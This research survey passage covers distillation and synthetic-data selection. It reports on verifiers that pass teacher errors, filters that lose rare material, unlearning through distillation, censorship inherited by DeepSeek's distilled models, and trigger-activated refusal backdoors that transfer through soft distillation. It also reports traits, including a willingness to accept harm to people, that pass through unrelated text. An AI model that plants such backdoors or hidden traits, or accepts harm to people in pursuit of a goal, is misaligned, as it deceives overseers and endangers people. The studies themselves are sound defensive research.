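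That gain appeared in all eight pairs of training runs. Verification also added 4.4 points with a different student and 5.5 with a different teacher. In the main comparison, it added 8.0 points on counting, where the teacher was weaker, and 3.4 on positions. We would expect this difference if the box checker works by removing the teacher's errors.

However, the centres of two boxes don't show whether the objects touch. The box checker treats "on top of" as "above", so it accepts a cup that hangs in the air over a table. The teacher's reinforcement learning had rewarded images by a similar rule, and the teacher had apparently learned to exploit it. On 200 prompts that call for physical contact, the original model scored 94.0 and the teacher scored 77.3.

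To test whether the box checker passed this fault on, the researchers put 119 "on top of" prompts into a training set of 1,000. The images for those prompts came from either the teacher or the original model, and either the box checker or a second verifier, called the split verifier, chose them. The rest of the training set was identical in all four conditions. The split verifier drops the rule about centres. It requires the detector to find both objects, then asks Google's Gemini to confirm from the picture that one object rests on the other, that they touch, and that the upper one isn't floating or fused with the lower. The table gives the students' average scores on the contact test.

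| Source of the "on top of" images | Box checker | Split verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.2 | 89.9 | +5.7 |
| Original model | 95.3 | 95.1 | −0.2 |

When Gemini reviewed the 119 teacher images that the box checker had accepted, it judged that 40 showed floating objects. Those 40 made up only 4% of the training set. The choice of verifier made almost no difference with images from the original model, which rarely drew floating objects.

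The second row of the table also helps to rule out scoring bias as an explanation. Gemini helped choose the images, and a similar kind of model scored the students, so the scores might have favoured images that such models rate highly. If they had, the split verifier should have raised the scores in the second row too. When another model rescored the students trained on the teacher's images, the gain was nearly the same, at 5.2 points.

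The researchers then varied the number of false passes directly. They took the teacher images that the split verifier had chosen and replaced some with floating images that the box checker had accepted. With 33 floating images, the student's contact score fell from 89.9 to 84.1. With 65 it was 81.8, and with 98 it was 76.1, slightly below the teacher's score. False passes made up only 9.8% of the last set but lowered the student's score by 13.8 points. Scores on the 1,400 prompts about counts and positions changed by no more than a point, so a developer who checked only those prompts would have missed the problem.

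A verifier's blind spot does no harm if the teacher never makes mistakes there. Qwen-Image, an image model from another family, scored 99.0 on the contact test. Students trained on its images scored 96.7 when the box checker selected the images and 95.3 when the images were Qwen-Image's first attempts. Likewise, the missing antivenom test in the snakebite example matters only because the teacher gets antivenoms wrong.

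The verifier in this study, a box checker, does not test whether objects touch. The training set has a picture for every "on top of" prompt, but some of the pictures are wrong, and the student learns from them that a floating cup is on top of a table. More "on top of" prompts would not fix this, because the same teacher would generate more floating cups and the same checker would accept them.

A stricter verifier can remove such errors but leave some prompts with no image. The researchers started with 198 "on top of" prompts and checked the teacher's first eight images for each. The box checker accepted at least one image for all 198 prompts, while the split verifier did so for only 141. A developer who switched to the split verifier would have had no image for the other 57 without generating more or using another teacher. The four-way comparison excludes these 57 because it used only prompts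 for which every condition had an image, so it may understate how often the teacher's images show floating objects.

The contact results rest on only three training runs per condition, and no person rated any image. Gemini judged the 40 floating images and is also part of the split verifier, so its verdict is not independent of the verifier. The split verifier drops a rule and adds a check, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The researchers traced only one relation in detail, although Gemini also rejected 13 of 57 images that the box checker had accepted as showing one object "below" another. The effect could be larger or smaller in text. Still, the steady fall as floating images were added is hard to explain unless the student was learning from them.

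### Prompt quotas that starved rare cases

Wang and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing the 1,000 prompts, and here missing content did harm the students. One method allotted prompts to each specific kind of failure, such as "five objects" or "below", in proportion to how often the student failed at it. Another set quotas only for broad classes such as counting and chose prompts at random within each. A third favoured objects that the original model often drew wrongly. The box checker had accepted the images in every case.

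On new prompts for five objects, the students scored 73.5 with the specific quotas, 59.6 with the broad ones and 59.0 with the difficult objects. They scored 69.0 with random selection that used the same mix of prompt templates as the specific quotas. The broad quotas and the difficult objects were both attempts to target weaknesses, but they did worse on this rare case than no targeting. The broad quotas also left only 24 prompts about colour, compared with 185 in the other sets, and scores on colour tasks fell.

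The specific quotas had no clear advantage over random selection across all 1,400 prompts, since their 1.1-point lead was within the variation between training runs. The damage from the broad quotas also did not show up on a public benchmark whose counting prompts mostly stop at four objects. All seven sets of prompts that the researchers tested scored between 59.5 and 60.2 on that benchmark.

### Sound material that filters remove

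The correct examples that a filter rejects are seldom a random sample. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these were rejected because of their language, format or notation. Rule-based checkers recognised 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, compared with 86% to 93% in maths. The answers left to train a student model would include fewer of the unusual ways to write a correct answer.

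Difficulty can have the same effect. In another study from the survey, a verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Even if a teacher solved many hard problems, this filter would remove about half of those correct solutions from the dataset.

Web text has no answer key, so filters have to judge its quality in other ways. A common method is to train a classifier to recognise text that resembles a chosen high-quality collection, then keep the highest-scoring pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that when the chosen collection was OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, the classifier seemed to associate quality with length, and shorter sentences were more likely to score highly. This unintended preference could reduce the amount of legal or scholarly writing that a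 filter keeps, although the finding concerns only length and doesn't establish which subjects were lost.

The preference used to filter image collections often comes from people. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give the example of LAION-Aesthetics, a family of datasets made up of images a model selected after learning human taste from a set of ratings. According to the documentation for those ratings, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, so images that appeal to other people may be under-represented.

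A filter can also discard rare material because its reference data is incomplete. For example, if a hospital in a city without snakes generated synthetic patient records and kept those most similar to its real ones, it would probably discard a realistic snakebite record. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, tested this kind of selection with image models. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties, so that each had a skewed reference set. In each of ten rounds, a model generated four times as many images as needed, a selection method chose a quarter of them by comparison with a reference set, and the next model trained on a sample of the images chosen so far.

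On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two of the three existing selection methods produced worse images than random choice. They scored 116 and 115 on the standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, against 106 for random choice. The third method scored slightly better than random choice, at 102, but its images covered less of the variety in the real data. When the reference set contained only aeroplanes, they quickly came to dominate the training data. With evenly mixed reference sets, selection was better than random choice, so the skew in the reference set appears to be the cause.

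The same two methods also did worse than random choice on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, although the images they selected covered slightly more of the real variety. On faces, all three methods did better than random choice. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces share so much structure that even a skewed reference keeps their basic features. The harm from an incomplete reference seems to depend on how different the missing cases are from the ones it contains.

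### Where repeated selection leads

The aeroplane result is an example of a more general tendency. If each new model trains on output that the same selector chose from the previous model, the models move towards whatever the selector prefers. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for a simple picture of how people choose among generated images. A model produces *K* candidates, and the selector picks one with a probability that rises with its score *r*(*x*):

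probability of picking *x* = e^(*r*(*x*)) / Σ e^(*r*(*xⱼ*)), summed over the *K* candidates

The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs. When *K* is very large, the probability of an output *x* changes in each round as follows:

new *p*(*x*) = old *p*(*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*)) / (average of e^(*r*) over the old model's output)

Small differences in score therefore compound. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sound but written in an unusual style, and the selector scores them 0.5 lower than the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Their share falls to 0.9% after five rounds and 0.07% after ten, even though the selector never rejects the style outright. The decline is slower with fewer candidates.

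If the models train only on selected output, the process ends with the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their original relative proportions, so some variety can survive among them. But selection only changes the shares of outputs that the first model could already produce. If that model had no chance of writing about snakebites, even a selector that strongly favors the topic can't introduce it. The proof assumes that every model learns its training distribution perfectly, so it leaves out losses from chance and imperfect training.

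A filter can skew the content of a dataset even when it selects for something else. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 images by how confident a classifier was in its answer, whatever the answer was. Over repeated rounds, the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of image than others. When they mixed real images into each round, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

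Real data has this effect because it guarantees rare material a minimum share of the training set. If half of every training set is an unfiltered sample of the real data, a topic keeps at least half its original share, however rarely the selector picks it. That minimum disappears when the real data keeps shrinking as a share of the whole. Qiao and colleagues prove, for data that follows a bell curve, that selection towards a fixed target eventually removes all variation, even if each round's data is added to the earlier data. The original data stays in the pool, but its share shrinks towards zero.

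Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reach a related result for a verifier that only accepts or rejects examples. They study linear regression, where the model is a list of numbers *θ* that predicts an outcome from some inputs. The verifier has its own estimate, *θ*c, and accepts an example if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining bring the model to *θ*c, whatever the true value is. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the value the model converges to.

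This explains how a biased verifier can look useful at first. A model trained on little real data has a noisy estimate, and filtering removes some of the noise, so the first rounds can bring the model closer to the truth before the verifier's bias stops or reverses the improvement. The proof covers only linear regression, but Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a small model that draws handwritten digits. The model improved quickly and then levelled off with strong verifiers, but plateaued early or got worse with weak ones.

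*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that users' average satisfaction still rises from one round to the next when a selector's scores don't match theirs exactly, as long as the two correlate positively. This offers little reassurance to users with unusual needs, because the average can keep rising while the few outputs that served them disappear.

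Developers can protect some rare material by selecting within categories. In the digit experiment, Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of images of each digit, because otherwise the digits easiest to draw would have dominated the training set. Within each digit, though, the verifier still rejected harder-to-draw forms more often, which the researchers give as one reason the images stopped improving.

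## When a student takes over its teacher's gaps and when it does not

If a medical dataset contains nothing about snakebites after filtering, a student that starts from random parameters and trains only on this dataset can't learn about them. A student whose pretraining data covered snakebites will probably still answer questions about them after training on the dataset, so a gap in the data doesn't necessarily produce one in every student.

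Inheritance also depends on whether the gap shows up in the teacher's outputs. A dataset full of refusals to answer questions about overdoses trains a pretrained student to stop answering them, but a dataset that never mentions overdoses does not. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities (soft distillation) can also pick up things that are missing from the teacher's sampled text, which is what hard distillation uses.

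### A skill the student never had

Some developers want a student to inherit its teacher's gaps. Unlearning means removing a skill or a piece of knowledge from a trained model, for instance because it could help someone build a weapon. Existing methods usually suppress the skill without erasing it, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the skill would be more thoroughly absent from a student trained on such a model's outputs than from the model itself.

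The experiments used small models trained for the purpose, which made it possible to control what each one had learned. In the language experiment, a model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model with the same architecture was trained on only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, one model was trained on all four operations, and the other on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

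The researchers first used the model without the skill as the teacher. Two students learned to match its full output probabilities on text that included the Korean or the multiplication and division. One started from random parameters, and the other was the model that already had the skill. By the end of training, both produced almost the same outputs as the teacher.

Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on the missing material for 500 steps, at several learning rates (the setting that controls how far each step changes the model). The student that started with the skill regained it quickly. The student that started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never had it. Testing the students' outputs before this training would not have shown that the skill was only suppressed in the first student and absent in the second.

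Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted skill, so the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers whose skill they had suppressed with three unlearning methods. Students that started from random parameters relearned the skill much more slowly than these teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A teacher whose Korean has been suppressed still holds traces of it in its parameters, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which don't demonstrate Korean.

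The benefit was smaller when the suppression was less effective. One method left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to lose. A better method left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%. The student trained from the first method's teacher resisted relearning less than the student from the better method, but still more than its own teacher.

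Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and using the damaged copy as the student:

student's starting parameters = (1 − *α*) · suppressed model's parameters + *α* · *β* · random noise

Here *β* sets the strength of the noise and *α* sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. A larger *α* made relearning slower, but the student then needed more training to recover the skills it was supposed to keep. For Korean, an *α* of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. The more of its old parameters the student keeps, therefore, the more easily a suppressed skill returns.

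These models were tiny, and half of the language model's training text was in the language it was meant to forget. Lee and colleagues also tried the damaged-copy method on Gemma-2-2B, a public model from Google, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. This again slowed relearning, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. They suspect they trained too little, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

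### Refusals in the distilled DeepSeek models

In practice, most students start as pretrained models with their own knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek made six smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 by training open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. R1 withholds many answers about Chinese politics, so these six models are a natural test of whether students learn to withhold answers they could already give.

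In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three models from other companies did not treat as harmful. R1 skipped its usual long reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China on 97.3% of these prompts, and refused the rest. The six distilled models gave stock answers or refusals on only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4%.

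Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that had triggered R1's censorship, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast with its students. Even so, almost none of this censorship reached the students. In a small trial by Fortune (2025), the distilled 8-billion-parameter model also answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. However, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the distilled 70-billion-parameter model refused requests about Tibet, human rights and China's political system that the original Llama model answered. The Naseh and Rager teams used different requests, so the rates of 0.15% to 0.30% may not hold for other ways of asking.

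These results may not hold for other languages either, because Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models only in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. In Chinese, R1 itself refused none of 32 sensitive questions, but 78% of its answers used the Communist Party's framing, which a count of refusals would have missed.

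The most likely reason for the low rates is that few of the 800,000 examples were about Chinese politics. Rager and colleagues note that R1's fine-tuning tasks were mostly logic, reasoning and coding. The distilled models gave few censored answers, and most of those were about Tiananmen Square. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored examples had slipped into the training data.

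Researchers added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the mixture. When asked 200 other questions about Taiwan, the model censored 82% of its answers if the mixture included 10 censored examples, and 95.5% if it included 30. When the 10 examples all used the same refusal sentence instead of R1's varied stock answers, the model censored 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn.

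The censorship also spread to other Chinese topics, and the student began to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. These changes were hard to detect from its benchmark scores. With 30 censored examples, it scored 81.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 84.6% with none, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 41.9% to 43.4%. This was one student and one subject, but the effect is too large to be chance. Earlier knowledge protects a student when the training data omits a topic, but offers little protection when even 3% of the examples are refusals.

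Whether a student inherits a gap may also depend on which parts of the teacher's output the developer keeps. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. For 72 of them, its written reasoning used words from the topic's name but its final answer used none. Training a student on the reasoning as well as the answers would at least expose it to those words. A teacher that refuses to answer also often retains the relevant knowledge, which is why the company Perplexity could retrain R1 into R1-1776, a version that answers such questions.

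The behaviour is still common in models that developers might choose as teachers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models, including ones that anyone can download, refuse requests about China more often than the same requests about a foreign or fictional country. Its experiments can't identify which stage of development caused this, so they don't show whether any of these models learned it from another model. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) lists the effect of distillation on refusal as a question for future work.

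### A shortcut that synthetic data did not strengthen

A teacher and a student can share a blind spot before distillation, particularly if they come from the same base model. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether synthetic data makes a shared blind spot worse. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This shortcut fails on "The nurse was thanked by the patient" and "The nurse thanked the patient". The HANS test set consists of pairs that expose this shortcut and two similar ones.

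Zhang and Pavlick used MultiNLI, a general dataset, to fine-tune one copy of Llama-2-7B to write sentence pairs and other copies to classify them. The six classifiers first trained on anywhere from none to all of MultiNLI's roughly 392,000 training examples. Each then trained further on up to 73,080 pairs, either synthetic or taken from MultiNLI. Zhang and Pavlick expected the synthetic pairs to raise accuracy on ordinary examples and lower it on HANS.

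That pattern appeared only for the classifier that started with 20,000 examples. The one that started with the full dataset also got worse on HANS, but not steadily. In most settings, classifiers did better on HANS with the original data than with the synthetic data, though the gap was smaller and less regular than predicted.

The probable explanation is that the synthetic data still contained exceptions to the shortcut. Of about 1.8 million generated pairs, 26,554 had complete word overlap, and 2,194 of those (8.3%) had a label other than "implies", compared with 10.1% in MultiNLI. The generator had therefore slightly strengthened the association between complete overlap and "implies", but exceptions made up about 0.12% of all its pairs, twice their share of MultiNLI.

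Zhang and Pavlick also built a synthetic set without exceptions, in which all the "implies" pairs, and no others, had complete overlap. Training on this set drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The set also made overlap far more common among the "implies" pairs, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing exceptions alone. The study covers one older model and looks closely at one shortcut, and blind spots with rarer exceptions could behave differently.

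### Hard and soft outputs compared

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and soft distillation by giving teachers a hidden property and checking whether their students acquired it. Some teachers had trained on questions from a benchmark and so did unusually well on it. Others had a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Here, the trigger made the teacher refuse almost every request.

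The students were Qwen and Gemma models, either the same size as their teacher or smaller. Each trained on 3,000 examples unrelated to the hidden property, either number sequences that the teacher had continued or answers to general questions from Dolly, a public dataset. The table gives averages over four students. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the refusal column shows results for the trigger that transferred best.

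| Training | GPQA accuracy | Refusals when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Number sequences, hard | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Number sequences, soft | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| General answers, hard | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| General answers, soft | 31.1% | 57.5% |

The backdoor barely passed through hard outputs. Across all four triggers tested, students trained on the teacher's text refused 1.7% of the time, slightly less than the untrained models. The teacher refused only when the trigger was present, and none of its sampled answers showed this behavior. Students trained to match the teacher's full probabilities on general answers also saw no examples of the backdoor, but they became much more likely to refuse.

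The choice of trigger also mattered. The most successful one combined several words that were common in the training text, such as "name" and "difference", so the students often matched the teacher's probabilities near parts of the trigger. After soft distillation on general answers, the larger Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time with this trigger, compared with 41.5% with a rare made-up word. Even when students train on full probabilities, they learn a narrow behaviour better if the training text is close to the situation that triggers it.

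The evidence that benchmark knowledge passes through number sequences is weaker. GPQA's test portion has only 198 questions, and most of the results come from a single training run. Mansurov and colleagues found that the smallest student scored 28.3% when trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher and 29.8% when trained on numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of three questions. The same comparison was more convincing on ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, where the student scored 47.4% with the ordinary teacher's numbers and 56.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher's.

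A teacher that refuses only when asked about overdoses resembles a model with a backdoor. A student trained on the teacher's written answers about other subjects will probably not acquire the refusal, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities (soft distillation) might. Soft distillation seems to preserve rare refusals for the same reason it preserves rare knowledge.

A teacher's full probabilities can even fill a gap in the student's training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Hinton and colleagues in which a student learned to recognise the handwritten digit 3 without training on any picture of one. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for pictures of other digits, including the probability that each picture was a 3. Training on hard labels would not have taught it to answer "3".

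### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues also found that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from text unrelated to that preference, an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After discarding every output that did not fit a strict number format, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such students also bring up owls in answers to everyday questions.

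The effect also appeared when the teacher produced code or written reasoning, and it passed on harmful tendencies as well as favourite animals. It generally did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had this effect on a GPT-4.1 nano student but not on a Qwen student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

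Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards it. A simplified version of the argument explains why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On any given input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student by a small multiple of *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that movement and *d* is:

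*d* · (*JᵀJd*) = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models have different starting points, the student can reduce the difference in outputs without moving in the direction of *d*.

The theorem covers one small step and does not guarantee a visible effect after real training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) repeated the method with prompted teachers and found that simple preferences transferred meaningfully in only one of four models. More complex biases, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the strength of the effect in a small model varied widely with the teacher's fine-tuning settings. Part of the signal was fairly simple, since artificial sequences that imitated the teacher's number frequencies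 retained 40% to 92% of the effect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the original study published in Nature in April 2026, confirms the main finding, but according to a press note from Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits were simple.

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, but it can't pick up a chance omission that way. Telling a teacher to love owls changes its probabilities on many subjects, so even the numbers it generates carry traces of the instruction. If snakebites are missing only because none of the 10,000 documents sampled from the teacher happened to cover them, the teacher is unchanged and those documents carry no trace of the omission. The student then lacks the topic only if it has no other source for it. If the teacher and student share a base model that never learned about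 snakebites, the student has the gap too, but it had the gap before it trained on the teacher's output.

Deliberate suppression is a mixed case because it changes the teacher's parameters. A student with the same base model could in principle pick up the suppression from unrelated text, but the backdoor experiment suggests that hard outputs seldom carry such a narrow change. The distinction also affects how a developer can repair the student. The developer can fill the gap about snakebites by adding documents on the topic, but can't remove the preference for owls by deleting documents about owls, because the dataset contains none.

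### When the base models differ

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, provide evidence that some tendencies do transfer between base models when the training data is ordinary text. They made two teachers by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. One became more willing to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other less willing. In their test, ManagerBench, a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The harm-accepting teacher avoided the harm in 24.9% of cases, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the original model in 50.6%.

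All three models then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could answer, so that the three datasets differed in wording but not in subject or correctness. None contained a harmful request or a refusal. The students came from other models: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B.

The students generally became better at the tasks, and their choices on ManagerBench moved towards their teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31.0% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 45.6% after learning from the original model and 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, the figures were 28.1%, 44.7% and 51.5%. The gap between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers was 27.7 points for Qwen and 23.5 for Granite, not far below the 31.4-point gap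 between the teachers.

A second pair of teachers, built from a Mistral model, had less influence on the students and almost none on Granite. Tests of whether students would comply with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The teachers were deliberately opposite, so two ordinary teachers would probably differ less.

A few word choices carried part of the signal. Tang and Yen looked for positions where the teacher that wrote the answer would predict the word that appears, but the opposite teacher would predict a different one. These positions made up about 2% of the text and mostly held ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome". Leaving them out of training cut the difference between Granite's two versions from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect.

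The difference remained in all nine combinations tested after another model paraphrased the answers. Later preference tuning on safety data made students more cautious, but Qwen students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm only 39.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for students of the original model. A smaller difference appeared even when students wrote all the text themselves and the teachers only scored it.

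These results seem to contradict the finding that subliminal learning needs a shared base model. The kind of data may explain the difference. A preference for one number over another probably means little outside one family of models, whereas ordinary words have similar associations across families. Neither study tests this directly. Every answer in the training set was correct, so a developer who checked them for correctness or subject matter would have kept them all.

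### Uneven losses on rare cases

A student can also lose something that its teacher has and the training data contains. Small students can't reproduce everything, and the training loss puts most weight on common cases. In the rash example, the teacher gave measles a probability of 0.90 and Kawasaki disease 0.01. If a student gives Kawasaki disease only 0.001 and spreads the remainder over the other diseases in proportion, the soft loss is about 0.014. The same tenfold error on measles gives a loss of about 1.85, some 130 times as much, so a student with limited capacity reduces its loss most by getting measles right.

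An average score can easily hide a gap in a student's ability. If rare diseases make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, while accuracy on the rest stays at 80%, the overall score falls only to 79.6%. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) objects to the common assumption that a student which matches its teacher on the main test has kept the teacher's ability. It recommends deciding which abilities a student must keep for its intended use and testing each one.

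*Agentic Large Language Models* predicts that the losses will also affect people unevenly, with students reproducing stereotypes more strongly than their teachers and producing worse text for some groups than for others. It bases this prediction on earlier research into bias in generated text. Directly comparing a teacher and its student on the same rare groups would provide stronger evidence.

### Students that surpass their teachers

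Perfect imitation would give a student all its teacher's errors and no others. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) works this out for simple neural networks. Let *f* be the correct answer, *t* the teacher's and *s* the student's, all as numbers, and measure errors by their average squares. Then:

student's error = teacher's error + imitation error + 2 · average of (*f* − *t*)(*t* − *s*)

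If the student copies the teacher exactly, the last two terms are zero and the two errors are equal. The student can do better only if the last term is negative enough to outweigh the imitation error, so the student's answer must differ from the teacher's in the direction of the truth. For example, suppose a snakebite calls for 10 vials of antivenom, the teacher's answer is 6 and the student's is 8. The teacher's squared error is 16 and the student's is 4. Something other than the teacher's answer has to move the student from 6 towards 10.

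A student's own pretraining can keep it from taking over its teacher's gaps. The distilled DeepSeek models answered questions that R1 censored, because the Llama and Qwen models they were built on had already learned about the subjects. In a milder case from Mansurov and colleagues' results, the Gemma teacher scored 88.6% on ARC-Challenge, while the model it came from scored 89.4%. The four students that started from that same original model all scored above the teacher, between 88.9% and 90.2%. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they fit the idea that a student keeps much of what it could do before it was trained on the teacher's outputs.

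A verifier can supply the correction as well, as the box checker did by rejecting the image teacher's miscounted pictures.

A student may also be less likely to inherit its teacher's random mistakes than its consistent ones. If a teacher gets a dose wrong in one answer out of ten, differently each time, the correct dose is still the most common one in the data, and the student will tend to give it. But if the teacher names the same wrong antivenom every time, the data contains no correct answer for the student to learn.

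### Conditions and outcomes

The table compares the main experiments. For students that started from a pretrained model, the second column lists what they could probably do before distillation.

| Experiment | Student beforehand | What the teacher's outputs carried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean or multiplication and division, new student | Random parameters | Full probabilities without the skill | Student lacks the skill and relearns it slowly |
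| The same, experienced student | Already had the skill | Full probabilities without the skill | Skill disappears from outputs but returns quickly |
| DeepSeek's six distilled models | Could answer political questions | Text with apparently few censored answers | 0.15% to 0.30% of answers censored |
| Taiwan questions | Could answer political questions | Text with 30 censored answers added to 1,000 examples | 95.5% of answers censored |
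| Word-overlap shortcut | Same base model as the teacher, same shortcut | Text that still included exceptions | No consistent worsening |
| Refusal backdoor, hard outputs | No backdoor | Text without the trigger's effect | Backdoor does not transfer |
| Refusal backdoor, soft outputs on general answers | No backdoor | Full probabilities, with parts of the trigger common in the text | 19% to 85.5% of triggered requests refused |
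| Preference for owls | Same base model as the teacher | Number sequences | Preference often transfers, but rarely between different base models |
| Willingness to accept harm | Different base model | Correct answers to science and reasoning questions | Strong shift towards the Qwen teachers, weaker towards the Mistral ones |

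## How an absence becomes permanent under repeated training

If a developer uses a student model that has learned nothing about snakebites as the next teacher, its output will lack the topic too, as will the output of every later model trained only on data from its predecessor. Researchers call each round of training a model and sampling data from it for the next model a generation. Even a topic that the first dataset covered can disappear over several generations.

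In the simplest theory of this loss, a model is a list of topics, each with a probability. The developer samples *n* documents from the model, and each topic's frequency in that sample becomes its probability in the next model. If 3 of 10,000 documents are about snakebites, the next model writes about snakebites with probability 3 in 10,000. Each new model is trained only on documents from the model before it, a regime called replacement.

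### Loss by chance

Population geneticists have studied the same process for about a century. In their Wright–Fisher model, a population has a fixed size, and each generation inherits its genes at random from the one before. In repeated training, a topic corresponds to a gene variant and a document to an individual. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that the two processes are mathematically identical, and compares the loss of rare items to rare surnames vanishing from small villages even though nothing selects against them. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the same correspondence for the words in a body of text.

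Let *xₖ* be the number of snakebite documents in generation *k*. Each of the next *n* documents concerns snakebites with probability *xₖ*/*n*, so:

expected *xₖ₊₁* = *n* · (*xₖ*/*n*) = *xₖ*

If the first model produces 1 document about snakebites in every 2,000, and every generation has 10,000 documents, the expected number about snakebites is five in each generation. The actual number varies, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 in the first generation, and each generation's number sets the rate for the next. If that number is ever zero, the next model gives snakebites a probability of zero and the topic can't return.

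To find how likely this is, suppose that every snakebite document leaves copies in the next generation. Each of the *n* draws picks a particular document with probability 1/*n*, so the number of its copies follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. It leaves no copies with probability *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. Let *fₖ* be the probability that a document has no descendants left after *k* generations. At the start *f*₀ = 0. After that, a document's line has died out by generation *k* only if the line of each of its copies died out within *k* − 1 generations. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies gives:

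*fₖ* = *e*^(*fₖ₋₁* − 1)

The first values are 0.37, 0.53, 0.63 and 0.69. The first generation contains about *np* snakebite documents on average, where *p* is the topic's original share, so the chance that the topic has disappeared by generation *k* is:

P(lost by generation *k*) = *e*^(−*np*(1 − *fₖ₋₁*))

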